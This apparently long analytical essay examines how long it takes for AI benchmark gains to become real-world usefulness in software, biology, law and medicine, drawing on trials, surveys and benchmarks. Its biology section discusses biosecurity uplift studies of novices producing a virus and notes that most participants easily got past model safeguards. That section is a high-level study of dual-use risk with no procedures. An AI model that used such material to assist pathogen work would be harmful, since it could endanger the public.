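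The lag seems shortest for tasks whose results a computer can measure. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. People can use the faster code as soon as it passes the correctness checks.

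The lag lasted longer for open-ended work. In November 2025, when the best SWE-bench Verified scores had already passed 70%, Claude succeeded at about 26% of the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it. By May 2026, it succeeded at 76%. Another copy of Claude judged these sessions. Staff also chose which tasks to hand over, so part of the rise could come from better choices. But such a large change in six months suggests that the models themselves improved at work that the benchmark had not covered.

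It is less clear whether the lag shrank from one generation of models to the next. The re-graded patches show no reduction up to September 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about a year behind its test results. Later evidence comes mainly from Anthropic, where many staff thought that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Code output per person more than doubled in the quarter when staff were using Mythos Preview internally, so a new model could change their work within months once they had suitable tools and habits.

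Other companies may not see such quick gains. Agents raised code output more than the older assistants did, but Chen and Stratton found no clear rise in finished software from either. Better models may therefore have shortened the lag for individual developers while leaving their companies with more code than they can review.

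## Biology: test scores against laboratory trials

A software developer can give a model a whole task and run the result, whereas a biologist can give it the planning and analysis but still needs somebody to do the experiment. A model may therefore answer questions better than experts do and still be of little help to someone working in a laboratory.

### Scores above the experts'

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 questions, many with images, about troubleshooting complicated virology experiments. The experts scored 22.1%, even though they could search the internet and answered questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8% (*Reasoning4Sciences*, 2026).

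Virologists who score 22% on this test may still judge most single statements correctly. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, explain that each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and that people and models have to pick out all the true ones. Someone with a 78% chance of judging each statement correctly, independently of the others, gets all six right on a six-statement question a little over 22% of the time. At 87% per statement, that rises to about 43%. So o3's score was double the experts', but the difference on single statements may have been nearer nine percentage points. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't ask a colleague.

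LAB-Bench, from 2024, covers more ordinary research work, such as finding facts in papers, reading figures, searching databases and spotting mistakes in laboratory protocols. Its questions are multiple-choice and usually come with the relevant figure or DNA sequence. Models came close to full marks or outscored people in several categories. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor with more than 1,900 tasks, in which models write their own answers and often have to find the right paper or file first. Scores were 26 to 46 points lower on the same kinds of task. Much of the models' apparent skill at biology research had depended on being given the right materials.

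Models have also beaten experts on a multiple-choice test about human pathogens. In mid-2025, models working alone averaged 41% and experts scored 31%, according to Zhang and colleagues. Newer models remain strong on biology benchmarks. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's latest flagship before its release in November, and the group's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable but not a distinct step up from earlier models.

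Models do much worse when a benchmark requires a complete piece of work. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests them on planning molecular cloning, the routine job of assembling a piece of DNA and copying it in cells. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall. On the 50 tasks that required a full protocol, it passed 27% of the time, and it failed all ten attempts on 14 of them. It usually had the basic knowledge, but its plans failed on points that an experienced molecular biologist checks routinely. On the other 36 tasks, at least one of the ten attempts was good, so a biologist who can recognise a sound plan could get far more from the model than a novice who uses the first one.

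*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026; unrelated to LAB-Bench) turned 20 real decisions from laboratory records into tasks. Each AI agent saw what the scientists had known at the time and had to choose the next step. The agents interpreted past experiments well, but the best two met only about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. Some of the shortfall may be reasonable disagreement, since a laboratory's choice isn't always the best one. But *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) also found that models were good at drawing conclusions from evidence and worse at guessing which approach an expert would think best.

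### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of AI help with physical laboratory work, which the research nonprofit Active Site organised in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Everyone spent four hours learning to use AI, and then the researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, including those released during the trial, with the companies' safety classifiers turned off.

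Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers told them what to achieve in each task but not how. Participants chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Three of the five tasks formed the core of the trial: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that can't reproduce by itself. Together they stand in for the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main question was how many people would complete all three.

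| Task | Succeeded with AI | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core (P = 0.759). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about three-quarters of the time.

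So few people finished, though, that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. To reach statistical significance, about 13 people with AI would have had to finish against the five without, more than two and a half times the rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting people's chances of finishing by about three quarters and with AI more than doubling them.

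Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, much higher than the rates they observed. Outside forecasters had also expected AI to help more. The team later calculated that, because so few participants succeeded, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore decent evidence against the huge effect some people feared, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

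Results on the individual tasks are a little more informative because more people succeeded at some of them. The gain in growing cells just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gain was larger and significant: 79.7% succeeded with AI, against 62.5% without it. Participants with AI also succeeded at that task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. But there were five tasks, so one good result could be luck.

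Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. (Active Site counts 16 of 17 in its summary.) These leads are not independent evidence that AI helped. Anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so a group that starts well will tend to lead at every later step. A model that accounts for this gave a probability of 81% to 96% that AI helped, depending on the task.

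The team pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the planned one. A modest benefit still seems more likely than no benefit.

### Wrong advice and unpractised hands

The usual explanation for the small effect is tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by watching and doing and can't easily put into words. This fits the low success rate at producing the virus and the fact that participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But growing cells also depends on tacit skills, such as keeping a sample sterile and judging by eye whether it is healthy, and more than half of the novices managed it without AI.

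*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a different problem, which researchers from SecureBio and the RAND Corporation found by rereading the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. Before assembling any DNA, participants had to pick the right pieces from a set and choose a method, a task that can be done on a computer and needs no manual skill. The original analysis recorded 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having asked for the right ones, but many of them had also asked for wrong pieces. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method.

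That left 29 people whose plan could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was up to 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count. The higher figure may slightly overstate the novices' lab skills, because people who choose well on paper may also be more careful in the lab.

In the transcripts, the models often gave wrong advice at this point. This helps explain why AI didn't make the task easier, but not why the task was hard, since the internet group had to make the same choices without AI and did about as well. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Part of the lag in the laboratory therefore came from the models' limited capabilities, and better models can shorten it even if nobody's manual skills improve.

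Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment is an obvious thing to ask about. Yet participants who used the models more or uploaded more images did no better at growing cells. These comparisons are hard to interpret because people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. METR's software developers kept believing that AI sped them up, although the measurements showed no speedup. People may correct such beliefs faster in a laboratory, because dead cells are easier to notice than half an hour of lost time.

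### Large gains on a screen

At about the same time, Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities, ran a study in which novices worked on eight sets of biology problems entirely at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered short questions, alternately with AI and with the internet only. Another 47, with scientific training outside biology and some programming experience, mostly did one long task each, with or without AI.

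The study's headline claim is that novices were 4.16 times more accurate with AI, but that figure is an odds ratio. Their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with AI, compared with 22.2% for experts. On the pathogen test, novices' scores rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, well above the experts' score. On a molecular biology test, experts still scored higher than novices with AI, 32.5% to 25.3%.

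The result differs from Active Site's mostly because of what people had to produce. A novice with a multiple-choice question can pass it to a model and copy down the reply, so the study was close to rerunning the benchmark with a person relaying the questions and answers. The person often lowered the score. The best model working alone got 49.2% on the molecular biology test, nearly twice the score of novices with AI help, and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, where assisted novices got 42.2%.

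Novices also had trouble telling good answers from bad ones. When participants with AI said they were completely sure, they were right about 45% of the time. Misplaced confidence loses one mark on a test, but it can waste a week in a laboratory, because the mistake comes to light only when the experiment fails.

AI made no measurable difference on one task, a long virology design exercise, where people without it scored 58.2% and people with it scored 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given both groups the main paper on the method. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. If their explanation is right, much of AI's value to a novice lies in finding the right source, and AI helps less once the novice has it.

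The study has weaknesses. Most of the evidence on short questions comes from ten people, a few participants found some of the questions online, and everybody knew which condition they were in. None of these weaknesses could plausibly explain a fivefold rise on the virology test. Novices did improve a lot on the on-screen tests, but the study doesn't show how much of that improvement would carry over to laboratory work.

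An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory partly tested that. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) asked ten novices to get harmless bacteria to make a precursor of insulin over several days. Those with AI did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with ten people only a very large effect would have been. The result is in the same direction as that of Active Site's trial, but it is very weak additional evidence.

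### What trained biologists gain

In software, AI helped juniors before it helped experts, but in laboratory biology the order may be reversed. A trained biologist can ask a precise question, notice that an answer is wrong and carry out a good suggestion properly. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that even basic university training may be enough for someone to get more out of a model than a novice would. Novice biologists also have no equivalent of running the model's code, which shows a junior programmer at once whether it works.

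In Active Site's trial, how much AI helped people grow cells didn't depend detectably on their experience of biology. But nobody had much experience, and with so little variation, the trial is weak evidence about whether experience matters.

The direct evidence on trained people comes from written tasks. In a 2024 OpenAI study, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about planning a biological threat, with GPT-4 or with the internet only. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, so the difference between them is only weak evidence that GPT-4 helps trained people more.

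Stronger models have produced clearer results. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the technical report released with the model in late 2025, biologists with doctorates did 1.97 times as well on a computer-based virology task with the model as with the internet alone. A later trial, in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, found average scores of 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without. The graders still found faults so serious that they judged no plan fully workable. A large gain in scores can still leave a plan unworkable, much as a software patch can be nearly right and still be rejected.

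OpenAI's latest system card adds a test in which the model predicts the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments by seven academics, and another in which it carries out laboratory work in a simulation (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* adds 100 tasks built on raw data from routine experiments, because the tidy charts in scientific papers leave out much of the ambiguity that scientists deal with. These tests are more realistic than a quiz about viruses, but they test the model by itself, so they don't measure how much a biologist gains from using it.

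A laboratory trial with experts would show that, but it would be hard to run. Luca Righetti, a senior author of Active Site's trial, writes for METR (2026) that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is harder to define for new research than for an established protocol. He wants researchers to start piloting such studies immediately.

### Practising scientists

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week.

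Seven hours is more than a sixth of a 40-hour week. The figure needs the same caution as those from the software surveys. The survey also covers many sciences, so it doesn't measure biology specifically. Two of the three organisations behind it sell or develop AI, although not all of its results favour AI.

About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. If a laboratory can test 10 ideas a month and its staff come up with 12, the backlog grows by 2 a month. If AI helps them come up with 20, the backlog grows by 10 a month, because the laboratory can still test only 10. Hall, who reported on the survey for *Scientific American* in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, also writes that scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

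More ideas could still be useful if AI also helped scientists pick the best ten. The September results on choosing the next experiment make that doubtful for now, at least without an expert to choose.

A disputed discovery from the same month suggests that AI may already do more in searching DNA databases. Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of Claude had searched such databases for 21 hours, or some 20,000 hours in total, and found a new system of enzymes resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. CNN's October article *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

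Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had steered the search more than the announcement implied. In September, Anthropic told *The New York Times* for the article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

The dispute is about who deserves credit and how independently Claude worked. If Claude found the system with little guidance, AI had by September 2026 done in a day something that specialists considered worth publishing. If people steered it closely, it helped experts who knew where to look work faster, which would also be useful. For the lag, this dispute matters less than the fact that the discovery came from a database search, which needs no laboratory. By early October nobody yet knew what the enzymes do, and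 finding out takes experiments.

### Lags that have ended and lags that have not

The obvious starting point for biology is spring 2025, when o3 overtook the virologists. The table counts from April of that year.

| Who, and at what | Best evidence | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Novices answering questions on a computer | Zhang and colleagues, mid-2025 | A few months at most, perhaps none |
| Trained biologists doing written or computer-based tasks | Anthropic's trial with Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | About 7 months at most |
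| Scientists in general, by their own account | Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 months at most, if their reports are right |
| Novices doing laboratory work | Active Site's trial, summer 2025 | Censored: over 19 months if only a significant trial result counts |
| Trained biologists doing laboratory work | No trial to date it by | Unknown |

The first three entries are upper limits, because the benefit may have begun before anybody measured it. The short lag for novices on a computer is also partly an artefact, because Zhang and colleagues used some of the same tests on which the models had already outscored experts. A novice needed only to submit what the model wrote.

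For novices in the laboratory, AI models have gone 19 months without being proven useful, but they may have become useful much sooner. Active Site's trial tested models from the summer of 2025, only a few months into that period, and it could have missed a moderate benefit even from those. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described greater uplift as something future studies might find. Newer models give better advice on assembling DNA, and if that advice helps people as much as it should, the lag may already have ended without anybody recording it.

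The lag depends on which benchmark it is measured from. The best model still fails about three times in four at planning a complete cloning experiment, so by that measure biology has not yet had its strong result and no lag has begun. People have read the 2025 virology score as an early sign that models can help with experiments, but it only showed how well they answer questions.

The distinction between novices and experts also matters for misuse. Nearly 90% of the participants with AI in Zhang's study gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards, so refusals would not have hindered many of them. In Active Site's trial, 5 of 76 novices completed the core tasks without AI. Completing those tasks is far from making a dangerous virus, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into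 one project. But the result means that AI doesn't have to supply all the skill a novice needs. A person with some training starts with more skill, and might need less help than any novice in these trials to become dangerous.

More frequent trials could date these lags more precisely. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, and four new frontier models came out while it was under way. Righetti estimates that the LAB-Bench benchmark cost more, at $2.9 million, and thinks trials are limited by a shortage of people who can run them rather than by money. Righetti proposes a trial about every six months, which could let researchers date the end of a lag to within half a year, provided that enough novices finish the work for a difference to show.

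## Law and medicine: examinations against practice

Lawyers mostly read, search and write, which a model can do without a laboratory. If slow experiments were the main cause of the lag, the lag in law should be short. Medicine falls between law and laboratory science, because a doctor has to examine the patient but can do much of the reasoning afterwards on paper. Both professions also test their members with written examinations, which gave AI companies a ready-made benchmark with human scores for comparison.

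### GPT-4 and the bar examination

GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Examination, which most American states use to license lawyers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023). OpenAI put this at about the 90th percentile of human candidates, and GPT-3.5's score of 213 at about the 10th.

Martínez (2024) argued in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* that GPT-4's reported percentile was inflated. It was based on a February sitting in Illinois, and many February candidates had already failed in July (Tech Brew, 2024). Against July candidates, the same score was at the 69th percentile. Against first-time candidates, Martínez estimated that GPT-4 was at the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays (quoted in Boing Boing's *ChatGPT not that great at bar exam after all*, 2024). The lawyer Ralph Losey writes in *Something Big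 Is Happening — But Not What You Think* (2026) that GPT-4's written answers were at about the 15th percentile among people who passed. The researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the examination rejected Martínez's conclusion (VnExpress, *Stellar or so-so?*).

GPT-4 passed whichever group it is compared with. But it did worse on the essays, and that result is more useful for forecasting because essays are closer to a lawyer's work than multiple-choice questions are. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) found the same split when law students used GPT-4 in examinations, which helped them with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays.

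### Law students with and without AI

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomized trial on realistic legal assignments, run in summer 2023, within months of GPT-4's release. After about two hours of training videos, 59 law students each did four tasks typical of a junior lawyer, two with GPT-4 and two without. The researchers paid them a flat fee and told them to imagine a client who wanted a small bill and to stop once the work was fit to show a supervisor. They then graded the results without knowing which work had been done with AI.

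| Assignment | Change in grade with GPT-4 (4-point scale) | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint for a federal court | +0.17 | −24.1% |
| Contract with a house painter | +0.24 | −32.1% |
| Page of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21.1% |
| Memo advising a client | −0.07 | −11.8% |

Only the contract's grade rose significantly, by about two-thirds of the difference between a B and a B+. The time savings were much clearer. Where GPT-4 improved the work, it helped weaker students most, but it saved slow and fast students about the same amount of time. The students timed themselves, and 22 people dropped out and were replaced, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

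The students also correctly judged which assignments GPT-4 had helped with most, and knew that it had improved their speed more than the quality of their work. The software developers in METR's study were wrong even about whether AI made them faster.

A later trial found gains in quality too. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 students at Michigan and Minnesota each did two assignments without AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, and two with Vincent AI, a legal research tool. Vincent AI uses retrieval, meaning it looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that, in the working paper, quality rose on four of the six assignments, by 10% to 28% with o1-preview and by 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. Neither tool improved the one business document, a non-disclosure agreement,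 and the evidence that they made the work more accurate was mixed. Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism, though o1-preview also deepened the analysis on three assignments.

Time savings were similar in the two trials, ranging from 12% to 32% with GPT-4, from 12% to 28% with o1-preview and from 14% to 37% with Vincent AI. The assignments differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a better model improved the students' drafts more than it sped up their work.

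The published version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five of the six assignments. The average gains in quality and speed are too small to produce the 130% figure. Even if o1-preview's largest quality gain (28%) and largest time saving (28%) had come on the same assignment, quality per hour would have risen by 78% (1.28/0.72 = 1.78). The 130% figure probably comes from averaging each student's ratio of quality to time, which gives great weight to a few who finished very quickly. The lower end of the range is a safer guide to what a typical student gained.

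There were 11 hallucinations (invented material, such as citations to cases that don't exist) in the trial work done with o1-preview and 3 in the work done with Vincent AI. With about 254 assignments per tool, that is one for every 23 assignments with o1-preview and one for every 85 with Vincent AI. At that rate, a lawyer who wrote one such document a week with o1-preview and never checked it would let through about two hallucinations a year. Schwarcz and colleagues found that Vincent AI did not add to the number of hallucinations, so by late 2024 retrieval had removed much of this problem.

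AI can help at one stage of a legal task and make good work worse at another. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a 2026 trial in which about 100 students summarised legal materials, applied them to a client's problem and then revised their memos. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Students who used it for the summary did 50% to 70% better at that stage and finished sooner. They also did better at the next stage, where nobody had AI, probably because they started from a better summary. When everyone then used AI to revise, some of the strongest memos got worse.

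### A tool for checking court files

Checking the paperwork in debt lawsuits looks more like office routine than a law school assignment. When somebody sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and the court has to check that the paperwork supports it. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles review up to 30,000 such requests a year and spend about four minutes on each. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the creditor. In 4% of them, defects such as an expired time limit should have prevented any judgment, and in 10% the creditor had asked for too much.

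The team built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and highlights the supporting passage in the original file. In a trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. Gains were largest where a reviewer would otherwise have to search many pages. The students had more time per case than the court's staff do, so the gain in accuracy would probably be larger in court.

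At four minutes each, 30,000 cases take 2,000 hours, so the same proportional saving would free about 520 hours a year, which is modest for such a large court. Catching some of the judgments that should never have been granted would matter more to the people who owe the money.

Much of the benefit may come from making the answers easy to check. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting the important parts of a complaint cut reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries of the same complaints did not save time or improve quality.

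### Most of the criteria, a quarter of the tasks

Vals AI, a company that tests models, published two reports in 2025 comparing AI products with working lawyers. The first, in February, covered tasks such as summarising documents and extracting information from them. For the second, *VLAIR*, law firms supplied 200 research questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing where they came from. The four AI products, including ChatGPT, scored between 74% and 78% overall, while lawyers from an American firm, working without AI, scored 69%. On accuracy alone, LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) gives the lawyers 71% and the AI products an average of 80%. The lawyers took about 23 minutes per question.

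The result somewhat overstates the products' lead. The lawyers wrote shorter answers, which lost marks when they left out something on the graders' list, even if a client might have preferred them. Companies could also withdraw before publication, and none of the three largest legal research platforms took part, so the published results may not be representative of legal AI products. Still, when Vals AI collected the answers in July 2025, cheap general-purpose AI was at least close to lawyers at answering a clearly written research question.

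Wally Boston's *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”* describes a study in which law professors preferred short AI answers on contract law to those of fellow instructors about three times in four. They flagged about 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with 12% of the instructors'.

Scores fall sharply when a benchmark requires finished work. Scale AI's PRBench, released in November 2025, uses professionals' criteria to grade answers to difficult questions in law and finance, and the best model scored 37% on its hardest legal questions. In a benchmark from the legal AI company Harvey, an agent receives a client's files and must produce documents. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) shows that, as of November 19, 2026, the leading model on this benchmark, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, met 96.3% of the criteria but passed only 27.1% of the tasks, because the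 work must meet every criterion to pass.

Both numbers can be accurate. If a model meets each criterion 96.3% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet every criterion on a 35-criterion task about 27% of the time. How much the remaining errors matter depends on what they are. A lawyer can fix a wrong heading in seconds, but if the agent has overlooked the deadline for suing, the client may lose the case, and the lawyer has to read the whole file to catch the mistake.

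The models also ranked in a surprising order. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 5% of these legal tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 16%, although Claude had been well ahead when Epoch AI's staff graded both on Epoch's own work. Simple favouritism probably doesn't explain the result, because two AI judges, one from each model's developer, graded the legal tasks. A model's usefulness in one kind of office work is evidently a poor guide to how it will do in another.

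Progress on legal benchmarks has been fast in 2026. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) report in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* that the best score on an earlier version of Harvey's benchmark rose from about 7% in May to 25% in October. The best score on LegalBench, an older test of legal reasoning, took more than three years to rise from roughly 64% to 89%. No model has fully completed a case on a benchmark of long legal cases from micro1, where Zhang, Esposito and Yang work.

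### Courts, clients and bills

Lawyers have used AI in court before learning to check it properly. In 2025, Vals AI reported more than 370 known cases worldwide in which AI had led practitioners to file invented citations or faulty analysis. In February 2026, Losey cited a catalogue of almost 1,000 decisions kept by the French legal scholar Damien Charlotin. The second figure may be higher because lawyers use AI more, because judges are more vigilant or because the two lists were compiled differently. Even a thousand cases is very few compared with the about 15 million civil cases that American state courts alone receive each year, but nobody knows how many invented citations go unnoticed.

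These cases show why liability slows lawyers down. A lawyer who signs a document is responsible for every citation in it, including any that an AI model wrote, and can lose their licence over mistakes. Choi and colleagues note that California's bar tells lawyers to review, validate and correct what AI produces. Lawyers can therefore use AI, but they have to check its output carefully, even if the model is almost always right.

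Clients can forbid AI altogether. Zhang, Esposito and Yang model the decision as a comparison between the benefit b that a client expects from AI and a feared loss, which grows with the value v of the case:

allow AI if b ≥ ρv

Here ρ is the share of the case's value that the client expects to lose because of AI. If a client expects to save $2,000 and thinks AI adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everything at stake, ρ is 0.001, and the client will allow AI in cases worth up to $2 million. A model with a tenth of the errors would raise that limit tenfold, but only once clients believed it made that many fewer errors. The theory implies that AI should reach small cases long before large ones, though Zhang, Esposito and Yang haven't tested whether clients with more at stake forbid AI more often.

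Billing by the hour weakens the incentive further. A firm that charges $600 an hour earns $6,000 from a ten-hour job. If AI cuts the time by a quarter, the firm loses $1,500 unless it raises its rate or finds other work. The 100 highest-earning American firms increased revenue by 13% in 2025, while billed hours in a sample of 50 of them rose by only 0.1%. Higher rates accounted for much of the growth. Clients were already moving routine work to cheaper firms before ChatGPT, so flat hours don't establish whether AI was saving time.

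Among 41 large law firms, those with less revenue per lawyer tended to have integrated AI more thoroughly, according to a survey of their junior lawyers. The correlation is weak, at 0.32, but it fits the idea that firms competing on price have more reason to save time.

Public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, have far too much work and don't bill their clients by the hour. If hourly billing were the main obstacle, they should have adopted AI early. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), Cheong, Liu and colleagues interviewed 17 people in public defence and found that cost, office rules, confidentiality and poor tools all limited their use of AI. The interviewees saw the most promise in using it to sort through large amounts of digital evidence, and the least in courtroom work and strategy.

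New Jersey's public defenders tried using AI to answer legal questions directly and to search case law. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that neither was accurate or verifiable enough, so the project settled on searching the office's own past briefs, which its lawyers already trusted.

### People without a lawyer

People who represent themselves in court don't need a licence or a client's permission, and they bear the consequences of their own mistakes. The share of civil cases in American federal courts with a self-represented party, excluding prisoners' petitions, stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades. It then rose to 14.5% in fiscal 2024 and 16.8% in fiscal 2025. Zhang, Esposito and Yang compared this with prisoners' petitions in the same districts, since prisoners presumably have much less access to chatbots. Relative to prisoners, self-representation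 had risen by 6.6 percentage points by 2025, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier trend.

The rise was largest where people have to write a complaint from scratch. Self-representation among people bringing civil rights cases rose from 26% to 38%, while small claims in California, which need only a one-page form, didn't increase. Both facts suggest that AI is at least part of the cause, although other gradual changes could have contributed.

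It is less clear whether AI helps these people win. Zhang, Esposito and Yang mention evidence that judges dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often. AI may be producing bad complaints, or people may be using it to file weak cases they would once have given up on. Either way, people without lawyers took up AI within about two years of GPT-4's release, faster than large firms visibly changed how they work, so liability and billing probably explain part of the firms' delay.

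### Patients and doctors

GPT-4 did as well on medical examinations as on the bar. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori et al., 2023) reports that it beat the pass mark of the American medical licensing examination by more than 20 points.

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025), a study led by the University of Oxford, tested whether such knowledge helps the public. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, one of two other models, or whatever the participant would normally use at home.

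| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group. They often left out important details, and when the model listed the right condition among several, they often didn't choose it. Two people described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain, and one got advice to seek emergency care while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. The novices who gained from AI in the on-screen biology study could give the model a complete question. Real patients have even less to work with, because they have no written description to copy from.

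Doctors know which details matter, but they too gained little from AI at first. In late 2023, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access must often have ignored or missed good suggestions.

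A second trial had a better result. In it, 92 doctors answered questions about treatment and next steps, which often have more than one reasonable answer. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues report that doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 improved the quality of these doctors' answers, whereas the law students in 2023 had mainly saved time.

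Written cases do not involve real patients. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a tool built on an OpenAI model. The tool checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes, but the clinicians decided what to do. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than those without it, but their patients did not recover measurably better. OpenAI and the company that runs the clinics carried out the study, so both had an interest in a good result.

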